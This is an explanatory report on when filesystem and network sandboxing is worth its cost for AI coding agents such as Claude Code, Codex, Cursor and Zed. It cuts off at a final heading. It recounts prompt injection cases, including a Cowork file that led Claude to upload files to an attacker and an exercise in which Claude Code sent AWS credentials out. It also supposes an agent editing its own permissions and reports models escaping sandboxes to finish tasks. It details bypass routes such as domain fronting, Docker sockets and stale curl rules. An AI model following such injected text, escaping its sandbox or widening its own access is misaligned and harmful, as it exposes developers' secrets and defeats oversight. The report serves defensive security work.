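# When filesystem and network sandboxing is worth its cost for AI coding agents

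## What a coding agent can reach and what a sandbox changes

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers commonly start such an agent on their own computer, where its commands run with the developer's own permissions. A sandbox limits what those commands can read, change and contact. The operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) enforces these limits from outside the agent. Someone has to set up the sandbox, some tools stop working inside it, and people have to deal with the exceptions. Whether a sandbox is worth this effort and disruption depends on what the agent could otherwise reach and how much the developer's other safeguards already prevent.

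### One failing test, from request to fix

Suppose a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A language model only produces text, so it cannot read or edit the file directly. The program around it, called the harness, gives it a set of tools. When the model's output contains a tool call, the harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* walks through this task in four turns of the loop. The model first issues a tool call to run `npm test`; the harness runs it, and three tests fail. The model then issues calls to read auth.ts and the matching test file. Next it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Finally it writes a short report with no tool call, which ends the loop.

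Many tasks run far longer. OpenAI's Codex works on the same cycle, and according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn of the conversation. Each result shapes the next call, so the sequence is not fixed beforehand. A denied call does not necessarily end the run. When a person or a rule denies a call, the model receives the denial as the call's result and, by Anthropic's account, typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

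The riskiest step here is running a short command such as `npm test`, whose text reveals almost nothing about what it will do. The command looks up a script in the project's configuration, the script starts a test runner, and the runner loads the project's code along with third-party packages. On the second run, it also executes the code the model has just written. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, says that coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, and that a program that checks commands beforehand cannot monitor what happens once a command starts another process.

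### What that command can reach

Operating systems are fairly good at protecting users from one another, but they do much less to protect a user from programs that the same user starts, including the commands an agent runs. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A command such as `npm test` may still need an administrator password to change the system's own files, but most of what a thief would want from a laptop is accessible from the developer's account.

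Without a boundary, the test command could read the private keys in `~/.ssh` (`~` is the home directory), which the developer uses to log in to servers and often to code-hosting services. It could read `~/.aws/credentials`, which may give access to a company's account on Amazon's cloud service. It could also read every other project on the disk and any `.env` files, where programmers often keep passwords and access tokens. Browser profiles, also in the home directory, hold history and login cookies, although browsers encrypt some of this data and some operating systems require the user's permission before a program opens certain folders.

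Writing files can do more lasting harm than reading them. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` whenever a new terminal opens, so a line that a command adds there will run again after the agent has finished. NVIDIA's team also points to `~/.gitconfig`, where a changed address can send data to an attacker, and to `~/.local/bin`, where a doctored copy of Python could take the place of the real one.

An unrestricted command can also use the network to fetch a program from any server on the internet or send a file to one. From an office or over a company VPN, it can contact machines that outsiders cannot, such as test databases, build servers and internal dashboards, some of which require no password because their owners trust everyone inside. With the right key from `~/.aws`, a process on the laptop can delete a production database in a data centre, which a backup of the laptop cannot restore.

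### Why an agent would do harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. This report adds a fifth, which is that an agent can run somebody else's hostile code without doing anything unusual itself. Any of the five could occur while the agent is fixing the login test.

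- An overeager action is a harmful step that the agent takes to finish the user's task but that the user did not authorise. The test fails for want of a login token, so the agent searches the developer's configuration files and uses a token that belongs to a different job.
- In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It empties a database before re-running the test, on the assumption that the database is a private test copy, when the whole team shares it.
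- Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads that tries to redirect it from the user's task. A line in a project's README file tells AI tools to send the contents of `.env` to a web address for checking.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Partway through the repair it changes its own permission settings so that nobody has to approve its later steps.
- Hostile code does its damage when the agent merely runs it. The agent downloads a missing package from a registry (a public service, such as npm or PyPI, that distributes software packages), and the package's install script, which runs during installation and before anything imports the package, copies the SSH keys.

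Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates every release for misalignment, and it attributed the past incidents it described to overeagerness. This is a developer's judgement of its own models, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two causes apart. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, reports that the company's models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The motive looks like overeagerness, but people would fear the same behaviour from a misaligned model. The company adds that stronger models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding paths that nobody thought to forbid. Better models may therefore change the mix of causes without making incidents rare.

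Hostile packages can cause damage even when the model has made no mistake and runs the same command the developer would have typed. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* lists malicious dependencies and compromised build scripts, along with prompt injection, among the sources of damage that a sandbox can limit.

An attacker can also reach the agent through the user. Anthropic reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude Code complied repeatedly. Because the instruction came from the user, a safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect.

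### Lowering the chance and limiting the damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training, clearer instructions, and having a person or program review actions before they run all make failure less likely. All of these measures can fail, because they depend on someone or something judging each action correctly.

A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, whether or not running it was wise. The operating system blocks the running process, and every process it starts, from reaching files or network addresses outside the boundary. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* emphasizes that this boundary holds whatever the model chose to run, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. This is the main benefit of sandboxing a command like `npm test`, whose name reveals little about what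 it does.

Filesystem isolation limits which files and directories a process can read or write, and network isolation limits which outside addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says a sandbox needs both. A hijacked agent with open network access could send out any SSH key it can read. Without filesystem isolation, it could gain network access by tampering with files that run outside the sandbox.

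With Claude Code's built-in sandbox switched on, the command that runs the login test can still write inside the workspace, the project directory where the agent is allowed to work, so the tests run and save their reports there as before. The command can't add a line to `~/.zshrc`. The sandbox blocks all outside addresses at the start, and Claude Code asks the developer the first time a command needs one. The developer can also prepare an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, paths or commands, with everything else refused. The sandbox's first drawback appears if the test needs a payment service on the internet, because the test will then fail or wait until somebody opens that address.

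By default, though, the same sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, until the developer denies those paths. A buyer therefore learns little from knowing that a product has a sandbox, because the damage still possible depends on the settings. A credential proxy can also keep secrets out of the sandbox altogether. It runs outside the sandbox and attaches secrets to approved requests, so the agent never holds them. Anthropic uses such a proxy in the cloud version of Claude Code for git, the tool that records and shares code changes. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the configured branch before adding the real access token. Because the token stays outside the sandbox, a stolen copy of the sandbox's contents would not include it.

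Even a strict sandbox leaves the project exposed, because an agent allowed to edit the code can also ruin it. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* acknowledges this risk and warns that data the agent can read can leak through any permitted network route.

The likelihood of a harmful action and the damage it can do also affect each other. A developer who turns on a sandbox may stop reading commands, which makes a harmful action more likely, while the sandbox limits the damage. This tradeoff can be sensible because much of a sandbox's benefit is uninterrupted work, which an assessment should count along with the losses avoided.

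### What a sandbox has to beat

A sandbox is worth having when the losses it prevents, beyond those other safeguards already prevent, outweigh its drawbacks. Accounting for those safeguards is the most important part of this comparison because few developers start with no protection.

The oldest safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for a person to approve a single action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's manual mode, only reads proceed without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Prompts don't require a special environment, but they only work if someone is present and paying attention. A headless run has no interactive session, so nobody can answer them.

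An automatic reviewer is a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and it is the default for interactive sessions in current releases. It targets actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that the reviewer reduces risk for most users but concedes that it does not eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Much of a sandbox's value depends on how often reviewers and tired humans catch dangerous commands, which is an empirical question.

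Bypass mode is a setting in which the agent acts with no permission prompts and no automatic reviewer. It costs nothing in interruptions and gives almost nothing in protection. Anthropic recommends it for isolated containers and virtual machines only. (A container is a packaged environment with its own view of files and processes, which normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.)

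Finally, a developer can run the agent on a disposable machine that holds only one project, and delete the machine afterwards. It might be a rented server, a cloud session or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly). Strictly speaking, this is also a sandbox, but it limits the risk by giving the agent a machine with few sensitive files or credentials, whereas a sandbox on a laptop restricts access to the many already there. The advantage shrinks as soon as somebody copies a production key onto the machine to make a task run.

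The value of a sandbox therefore depends on the protections already in place. If the agent runs in bypass mode on a personal laptop, nearly every loss the sandbox stops would otherwise have happened. If a good reviewer is already in place, the sandbox helps only by stopping harm the reviewer would have missed. Inside a fresh virtual machine with no secrets and no route to the company network, a second boundary around each command may add little protection.

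Published advice differs on how much isolation developers need. Anthropic doesn't list isolation as necessary for manual or auto mode, though it describes a sandbox under auto mode as an extra layer of defence. It requires isolation for unattended runs in bypass mode. NVIDIA's team is stricter and calls three controls mandatory: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to the agent's configuration files. It cites the risk of prompt injection and expects that people who must approve every action will start approving without looking. The two disagree largely about how much risk remains after a permission prompt or a reviewer has checked an action, and that risk may differ between a developer's own small project, a stranger's repository, and an overnight run.

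## How filesystem and network limits work

Suppose the agent fixing auth.ts runs `npm test` again on a Linux laptop, this time with Claude Code's sandbox on. One of the project's third-party packages is malicious. When the test runner loads it, the package starts a script that tries to add a line to `~/.zshrc` and then upload the project's `.env` file to a website. Neither attempt appears in the text of the command.

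### From policy to refusal

Claude Code first builds a policy that sets out what the command may read, write and contact. According to Anthropic's current sandbox documentation, the command may write to the working directory, a temporary directory, and any other directories the developer has added. Claude Code merges the path lists from the developer's, project's and company's settings and shows the result in a panel. It then blocks writes to certain files in the workspace that the agent could change to widen its access, such as Claude Code's own settings and git's hooks (scripts that git runs automatically at steps such as a commit).

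Next, Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap, a small Linux program that gives a process a restricted view of the machine. A simple example from Zed, a code editor whose built-in agent also uses bubblewrap, is `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello`. Bubblewrap creates a namespace (a separate view of the system's files, devices or network), mounts the real disk there read-only, and runs `echo` inside it. Without the mount, the namespace would contain no `echo` to run. For a coding agent, further options make the workspace writable.

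The test runner, the hostile script and anything the script starts all inherit this view. When the script tries to open `~/.zshrc` for writing, the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system", even though the developer owns the file and could edit it from any other terminal.

The upload fails because the command also runs in its own network namespace, which has no connection to the laptop's network. An attempt to connect directly produces "Network is unreachable". The only way out is through a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Requests reach the proxy through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, as Anthropic explained when it launched the feature in October 2025. Claude Code sets standard variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which curl, npm and similar tools read to find the proxy. A hostile script can ignore these variables,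 but it still has no other route out.

The proxy compares the requested hostname with the allowlist. The attacker's site isn't on it, so the script waits while Claude Code prompts the developer to allow or refuse the connection. The attempt ends if the developer refuses; otherwise the host stays allowed for the rest of the session, or for later sessions too if the developer chooses not to be prompted again.

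Even for an approved name, the proxy looks up the address and refuses to connect if the name leads only to the machine itself or to certain local addresses. One of these is 169.254.169.254, where cloud servers commonly offer credentials to the programs running on them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar check in Codex's optional proxy and acknowledges that whoever controls the name can bypass it by changing the address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding.

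### What Seatbelt, bubblewrap, Landlock and seccomp restrict

On a Mac, the limits are enforced by Seatbelt, which Apple ships with the operating system. The agent program starts each command through `sandbox-exec` and supplies a profile, a set of rules about files, directories and system calls (a program's requests to the kernel). The rules apply to the command and all its descendant processes.

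*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) explains how the code editor Cursor generates its sandbox profile at runtime from the project's settings, the company's settings and a file listing what the agent should ignore. One rule denies writes to anything under `.git/hooks`. Cursor uses Seatbelt instead of virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory, or containers, which would have run only Linux programs. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome still depends on it.

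On a Mac, a Seatbelt profile also has to restrict requests to other programs. Otherwise, a command that can't write to the home directory could use a system service to launch a second program outside the sandbox. Zed's profile therefore permits only a list of system services that developer tools need. It excludes the services for launching programs, accessing the clipboard and capturing audio.

Linux has no single equivalent, so products combine several parts:

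- Bubblewrap controls which files and networks a process can find at all. It uses the kernel's namespaces and can do so without administrator rights.
- Landlock is a kernel feature that restricts which files a process and its children can use. Cursor uses it to make ignored files unreadable, by placing locked copies over the originals.
- Seccomp filters system calls. It can forbid a whole type of call, such as one that creates a certain kind of socket, but it can't easily tell which file a call refers to. The call passes the location of the file's name in memory, and the filter can't look there.

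Agents differ in which Linux sandboxing mechanism they try first. Codex uses bubblewrap with seccomp and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, keeps Landlock as a fallback for systems where that combination won't work. Cursor tries Landlock first and falls back to bubblewrap. For most users, the choice matters less than whether every part of the sandbox is present.

On Linux, Claude Code blocks Unix domain sockets with a seccomp filter, which is an optional install. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, listens on such a socket and usually has administrator rights. A command that can reach Docker's socket can use Docker to gain access to the host system, because the sandbox's file limits apply to the command but not to Docker.

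### Why a check on the command's text isn't enough

Rules inside the agent program, such as a ban on every command that begins with `git`, don't give the same protection, because an agent can get the same effect with a differently written command. Zed has long offered such rules and says they can't do this job. To change the `.git` folder, an agent could put the command inside `bash -c`, assemble it from a variable, write it to a script and run the script, or do the work in Python.

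Every program changes files through system calls, and the kernel checks each call against the limits on the process that made it. The kernel therefore doesn't need to recognise any of these variants, and the limits still apply three or four processes below `npm test`.

Text rules are useful for granting narrow exceptions. Claude Code lets a developer list commands that may run outside the sandbox, and it matches them by their text. If the list contains `docker compose *` and a build script calls Docker internally, the command that starts the script doesn't match, so the build stays in the sandbox. A missed match like this only breaks a useful command, which is safer than letting a harmful one through, as a missed match in a ban does. Exceptions still need care, because if an excluded command runs a script from the workspace, the agent can rewrite that script first.

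### Why each half needs the other

In October 2025, Anthropic argued for combining filesystem and network limits. The argument is easy to accept for stolen keys, but Anthropic also claimed, less obviously, that an agent without filesystem limits can defeat the network limits.

Without filesystem limits, a sandboxed command could get around the network limits by planting code that runs later outside the sandbox, such as in a shell startup file or a program the developer uses every day. That code would have full network access and could upload data the sandboxed command could not. The command could also edit Claude Code's settings to give itself more access on the next run.

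The table covers five harms. "File limits" here means the common default, in which commands can write only to the workspace but can read most of the disk. "Network limits" means an allowlist of a few trusted sites.

| Harm | File limits only | Network limits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen SSH key | No protection: the command reads the key and uploads it | Stops a direct upload, but planted code can upload the key later | Stops it, unless an allowed site accepts the upload |
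| Altered shell profile | Stops it | No protection | Stops it |
| Deleted home directory | Stops it, though the workspace remains exposed | No protection | Same as file limits alone |
| Downloaded malware | Malware arrives and can contact its owner, but can't install itself outside the workspace | Stops downloads from unknown sites; malware from an allowed site can change any file | Stops unknown sites; confines malware from an allowed site |
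| Leaked source code | No protection: the agent has to read the code to do its work | Stops a direct upload, but planted code can upload it later | Stops it, unless an allowed site accepts the upload |

Anthropic's argument holds up well, although network limits depend on file limits more than file limits depend on them. Even without network limits, file limits can stop an agent from deleting the home directory or altering the shell profile. Network limits alone protect secrets only until somebody runs an altered program outside the sandbox. That may never happen on a disposable machine that nobody uses afterwards, so network limits alone are more reasonable there.

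Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting that turns off the filesystem limits but keeps the network limits, for people who mainly want to control where commands connect. Anthropic's documentation warns that a command could then widen its own access, and recommends the setting only for trusted workloads. Claude Code ignores the setting when it comes from a project's own files, so a downloaded repository can't use it to remove the filesystem limits.

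The launch post also said that a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". The current documentation says that the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete boundary. The later wording fits the right-hand column of the table better.

### Blocking writes and blocking reads

File limits that also covered reading would change the first row of the table, because a command that can't open `~/.ssh` can't upload the keys stored there, even if the network is open. But most products restrict writes tightly and leave reads largely open.

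Reads are harder to restrict than writes because a test run writes to few places but reads from many, including system libraries, language runtimes and the certificates that secure web connections. If a policy omits one of these, the command fails, often with a confusing error. Hiding secrets can also block legitimate work. For example, if a developer hides `~/.ssh`, git can no longer use the key files there to fetch code from a private server.

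This choice leaves secrets protected almost entirely by the network limits. The hostile script can read SSH keys and cloud credentials, and only the blocked connection stops it from sending them to the attacker. One careless approval of an unfamiliar host removes that protection for everything the script can read, including files from unrelated projects.

Developers can close the gap if they know about it. OpenAI's recipe for Codex denies reads across the whole disk, then allows them in the workspace and a minimal set of system paths, such as `/usr/bin`. In Claude Code, a developer can deny the home directory and allow the current project, or turn on one setting that blocks reads outside the working directories. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar option, added on 1 October 2026, that lets sandboxed commands read only the workspace, the system paths that common tools need, and any paths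 the developer lists. All three products now offer this kind of restriction, which suggests the compatibility problem is manageable, but none has made it the default.

File rules don't cover secrets in environment variables, which are named values that a command inherits from the program that started it. Developers often store access tokens there. Claude Code can remove listed variables before a sandboxed command starts, or give the command a placeholder that the proxy replaces with the real value in outgoing requests. But Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so it protects only the variables a developer lists.

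The limits on commands don't automatically cover the agent's other tools. In Claude Code, the tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. Denying access to `~/.ssh` in the sandbox settings therefore restricts sandboxed commands but not the file-reading tool. Zed, by contrast, applies its network limits to the agent's fetch tool.

### Defaults in four products

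Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains. Zed's sandbox has been on for all users since release 1.14. Claude Code's is off until someone enables it. Cursor recommends a mode that runs shell commands in the sandbox when possible and sends the rest to an automatic reviewer. The table lists the defaults given in the vendors' documentation.

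| Product | Sandbox | What sandboxed commands can read | Network at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On in the default mode | Most of the disk, unless the developer adds a rule against it | Closed; Codex asks before running a command that needs it |
| Claude Code | Off until enabled | Nearly the whole computer | Once the sandbox is on, closed to every host not yet approved |
| Cursor | On where possible in the recommended mode | Files outside the workspace as well as inside | Open to nearly 100 built-in hosts |
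| Zed | On | Most of the disk | Closed until the developer approves access |

By default, Cursor allows network access to a built-in list of domains that covers the main package registries and code hosts, so an agent can install common dependencies without stopping to ask. But the list also includes github.com, every subdomain of googleapis.com, and Cloudflare's storage domain. An attacker can open an account with any of these services and receive files there. Anthropic warns about this danger in its documentation, using github.com as the example. Since Cursor also lets commands read outside the workspace by default, its default configuration protects secrets the least of the four. Developers can fix this by limiting network access to their own list of domains, restricting reads, or both.

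Codex blocks network access by default. If a developer turns it on for workspace mode and configures nothing else, commands can connect to any site. The allowlist, which limits connections to chosen sites, is a separate feature that is also off by default, and OpenAI notes that it has no effect until network access is on. A developer who only wants to reach one package registry could easily allow far more.

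Claude Code's network limits depend on its approval mode. In a normal session, a person decides whether to allow each new host, and in auto mode the automatic reviewer decides. In bypass mode, Claude Code allows hosts outside the allowlist unless the developer or an administrator has made the list strict. Without a strict list, an enabled sandbox does almost nothing to limit network access in the mode with the fewest other safeguards.

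Products also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands without it unless it is set to exit. Zed may do the same on Linux, with a warning in the command's output. With permission profiles, a newer way to configure its sandbox, Codex won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. On Windows, Codex has a native sandbox, while the other three need the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows.

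A developer might not notice for months that the sandbox isn't working. To test it, Anthropic's documentation suggests asking the agent to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. The request has to go through the agent because a command typed directly into Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox.

### NVIDIA's three mandatory controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team chose its three mandatory controls to stop the most serious attacks that prompt injection makes possible. One limits filesystem access, another limits network access, and the third covers files that the workspace boundary misses.

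**The team recommends blocking network access to arbitrary sites**, because an open network can let attackers in as well as let data out. A hijacked command can open a remote shell, which lets someone elsewhere run commands on the developer's machine and look for further weaknesses. The team recommends a tight allowlist, and also trusted servers for looking up domain names, since an attacker can hide stolen data in the lookups. It would have a person approve each exception every time it is used, a standard that Claude Code's session-long approvals don't meet.

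Blocking writes outside the workspace stops one bad command from gaining lasting access through startup files. The team wants the operating system to enforce the block. For known sensitive paths, it wants company policy to block writes even if the user approves them. Other writes outside the workspace may go ahead with manual approval.

**This control blocks writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.** Many of these files are inside the workspace, where the second control permits writing. They can define hooks or start MCP servers (add-on programs that give the agent extra tools), and both often run outside the sandbox. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md can steer the agent in every later session. A malicious hook in the shared repository can affect everyone who copies the project. The team would allow people to change these files only by hand, with no option to approve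 an agent's edit.

NVIDIA recommends limits on reading outside the workspace but doesn't make them mandatory. That makes sense if the allowlist is as tight as NVIDIA asks, but read limits should be mandatory when the list is as broad as Cursor's.

Products vary most in how well they meet the third control. Codex makes its `.codex` folder and the project's whole `.git` folder read-only. Claude Code protects its settings, hooks and skills (packaged instructions and scripts for particular tasks), and no allow rule can lift the protection. But by default, a person or the automatic reviewer can approve a second attempt outside the sandbox, which is the kind of exception NVIDIA wants to rule out. The profile that Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland published for Cursor in February 2026 protected most of the `.cursor` folder but left its rules, commands and skills writable. A hijacked command could have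 changed them to influence later sessions without writing outside the workspace.

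## What a sandbox leaves open and what stronger isolation adds

If every sandbox limit holds, the hostile package in the auth.ts project can't edit `~/.zshrc` or connect to its author's website. It still has everything the test command needs, including the project's files, permission to change them, and perhaps access to a package registry and a token for a payment service. Nobody can prevent all the harm this access makes possible without also stopping the tests.

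### Damage and secrets in the workspace

A sandbox doesn't protect the project itself, because the agent needs write access to the workspace to do its job. It can delete the source directory or badly rewrite forty files without breaking any sandbox rule. Git can restore what the developer has committed, but not uncommitted edits.

The agent may be able to damage the local git history as well, because git must write to it to record commits. If the developer uses git worktrees (several working copies that share one history), Anthropic's sandbox also allows writes to the shared `.git` directory, so a command in one working copy could damage another's branches. A copy of the repository on a server, where the agent can't overwrite it, is a safer backup.

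Some products limit what the agent can do to the original files. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can open a folder as read-only, or as writable with deletion blocked. Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in its own microVM, lets the agent edit the real project by default. Docker's *Security model* describes a clone mode, in which the agent can only read the original repository and works on a private copy. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes another option, an overlay filesystem, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone applies or discards them.

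None of this hides secrets that are already in the project. Even read-only access to a code directory can expose them, and Anthropic's guide lists the usual places: `.env` files, registry tokens in `.npmrc` and `.pypirc`, private keys, and Google Cloud service-account files. A rule that confines reading to the workspace protects `~/.ssh` but leaves these files readable. The developer can block them by name unless the tests need them. If they do, it is better to give the tests a credential that would do little harm if stolen, such as the password to a test database of made-up customer data.

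### Data sent to a permitted destination

Some approved sites accept uploads from anyone. Anthropic found this out with Cowork, which can't work without api.anthropic.com on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and uploaded them through Anthropic's file service to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

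Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as permission to do anything the site allows. It fixed this case by adding another proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that rejects requests to Anthropic's API unless they carry that machine's session token. Anthropic could do this because it controls the service and issues the tokens. A developer who allows github.com has a harder job, because Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default and so can't distinguish uploads to the developer's account from uploads to a stranger's.

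The proxy also relies on the hostname that the command supplies. A command can sometimes reach sites outside the allowlist by naming an allowed host in the visible part of a connection and a different host in the encrypted part, a technique called domain fronting. Preventing this requires a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points out that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. Stricter settings don't change this, so a company that can't let its source code leave its own machines needs another way to run the model.

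### Tokens the agent can use but not see

A credential proxy keeps a coding agent from stealing a token, but the agent can still use the token for anything it permits. Docker gives the example of SSH keys, which many developers keep in a helper program called the SSH agent that signs login requests for them. Docker Sandboxes can forward a connection to that program into the microVM, so processes inside can request signatures without holding the private keys. A hijacked coding agent couldn't copy the keys, but it could still log in as the developer to any server that accepts them, if the network rules allow the connection.

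The fix is mostly up to whoever issues the token. A read-only database token limits the damage in a way no laptop setting can, because the sandbox treats both a harmless query and a command to delete every customer record as traffic on an approved connection. Anthropic says companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to production.

### Code that later runs somewhere else

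Everything the agent writes is meant for use outside the sandbox, and it can be used there well before anyone merges the change. If a developer checks the repair by running `npm test` in an ordinary terminal, the test code the agent just edited runs with the developer's full rights. A hijacked agent that can't read `~/.ssh` could write a test that reads it when the developer runs the tests. After a merge, the same code can reach colleagues' laptops, build servers and production.

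An agent's honest mistakes can get out of the sandbox in the same way. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one on SecureVibeBench, a benchmark of 105 programming tasks in C and C++. The best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. The benchmark's designers built the tasks around vulnerabilities from real projects, so this figure can't be used to estimate the rate for ordinary edits like the login fix. Still, the result suggests that agent-written code needs the same review whether or not the agent worked in a sandbox.

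### How exceptions add up

A sandbox also tends to get weaker with use, because developers add exceptions to solve real problems and those exceptions don't expire. Suppose our developer works on a Mac. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, fails its certificate checks in the sandbox, so the developer adds `gh *` to the commands that run outside it. Pushing code over SSH fails too, so the developer also adds `git push`. Then a test needs a server that is already running on the laptop, and the developer turns on access to local ports, which exposes every other service listening on the machine, including debuggers that don't require a password. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice includes all three fixes, with warnings.

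People also create exceptions without realising it. A rule that lets the agent's web tool fetch from a site also lets sandboxed commands connect to that site.

The least obvious gap is that an old permission rule can let a command bypass the sandbox's network limits. A developer tired of prompts may have allowed every `curl` command before the sandbox existed. When the sandbox blocks a `curl` command, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, and the old rule approves the retry without a prompt. `curl` is one of the commands an attacker would most want, since it sends and fetches data. Developers can turn off these retries, and anyone with a long list of old rules probably should.

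Companies have a similar problem when rules come from several sources. The University of Vermont's August 2026 guide, *claude code permissions sandboxing*, warns that Claude Code merges the sandbox's file rules, so users can widen their own access. Administrators can lock some lists, including the approved network domains, but Anthropic's documentation says they can't lock a developer's own list of excluded commands or extra writable directories.

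Rashidi attributes many such failures to systems that check an authorisation once and then trust it indefinitely. PORTICO, a research design in the survey, instead issues permissions that expire when the subtask that needed them ends. Claude Code now does something similar for network access in auto mode, where an approved host stays open for a single command. This is a much better way to handle exceptions than a permanent list, because the developer has to remember to remove permanent exceptions.

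### What each tier shares with the host

Stronger isolation helps with only some of these problems. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, distinguishes the boundary between the agent and its host from the boundary between the agent and other machines. A stronger tier of isolation mainly improves the boundary with the host. The boundary with other machines still depends on network rules and tokens at every tier.

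| Tier | What separates the agent from the host | What they still share | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Rules that the host's kernel applies to the agent's processes | The kernel and, by default, most readable files | Blocks writes outside the workspace and unapproved connections |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any folders or sockets the developer connects | Hides the rest of the home directory |
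| Container with gVisor | A second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program | Connected folders and a small part of the host's kernel | Makes attacks through kernel bugs much harder |
| MicroVM | A virtual machine with its own kernel | The physical machine, connected folders and any forwarded sockets | Separates the kernels and can run its own copy of Docker |
| Separate remote machine | A different computer | The repository and whatever tokens or network links the agent gets | Removes the laptop and, usually, the office network |

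A process sandbox runs programs on the developer's own computer but removes some of their access to it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, but Anthropic also publishes the sandbox runtime, a separate tool that applies the same kind of limits to the entire Claude Code program, including hooks and MCP servers. In both cases, the agent's commands use the host's kernel directly, so a kernel bug could let them escape the sandbox.

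A container holds only what its image contains and what the developer attaches, so `~/.ssh` is absent unless somebody adds it. This protects secrets in the home directory much better than a sandbox that leaves most files readable. But Anthropic's guide says a container's strength depends on its setup. A container with the whole home directory attached protects very little. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) notes that containers give code direct access to some of the kernel's functions, which is one reason Amazon built Firecracker, its own microVM software.

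gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. The substitute, called the Sentry, is written in Go, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and it answers the agent's system calls itself. When a program asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a private table and the host's kernel never receives the request. Some requests do require help from the host, and the Sentry then makes its own, limited calls. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to defeat both kernels to break out, and they share no code. The same document is frank about what remains: someone who takes over a program in the sandbox still has everything the configuration lets that program reach.

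A microVM gives the agent its own Linux kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that processes in one of its sandboxes can't see the host's processes or any files outside the defined boundary. A microVM can also remove the need for some exceptions to the sandbox. Docker commands don't work in Claude Code's process sandbox, so developers exclude them from it, which gives those commands full access to the laptop. Docker Sandboxes puts a separate copy of Docker in each microVM, so the same commands can run there without touching the host's Docker.

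The order of the tiers in the table is sensible, but it rests mostly on reasoning about their designs, with little evidence to support it as a ranking. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer, because a virtual machine also depends on complicated supporting code. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank microVMs against Apple's Seatbelt, because that comparison depends on the attacker one has in mind. Rashidi found that none of the five isolation papers in the survey had tested its design against an access-control system on a shared benchmark.

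Running an agent on a separate remote machine limits what it can reach if it escapes its sandbox. Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, run in a virtual machine that the company manages, with no connection to the developer's disk. A hostile command that took full control of that machine couldn't read the SSH keys on the developer's laptop, but it could still misuse the repository and any access the agent was given for the job.

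No tier prevents misuse of secrets the task needs, data leaks through permitted destinations, misuse of valid tokens, or bad code that people later run. A microVM with open internet access and a real `.env` file protects that file less well than a process sandbox with a short, well-chosen allowlist. Most developers should therefore tighten the network rules and remove valuable secrets before they move to a stronger tier.

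### Why Anthropic uses three tiers

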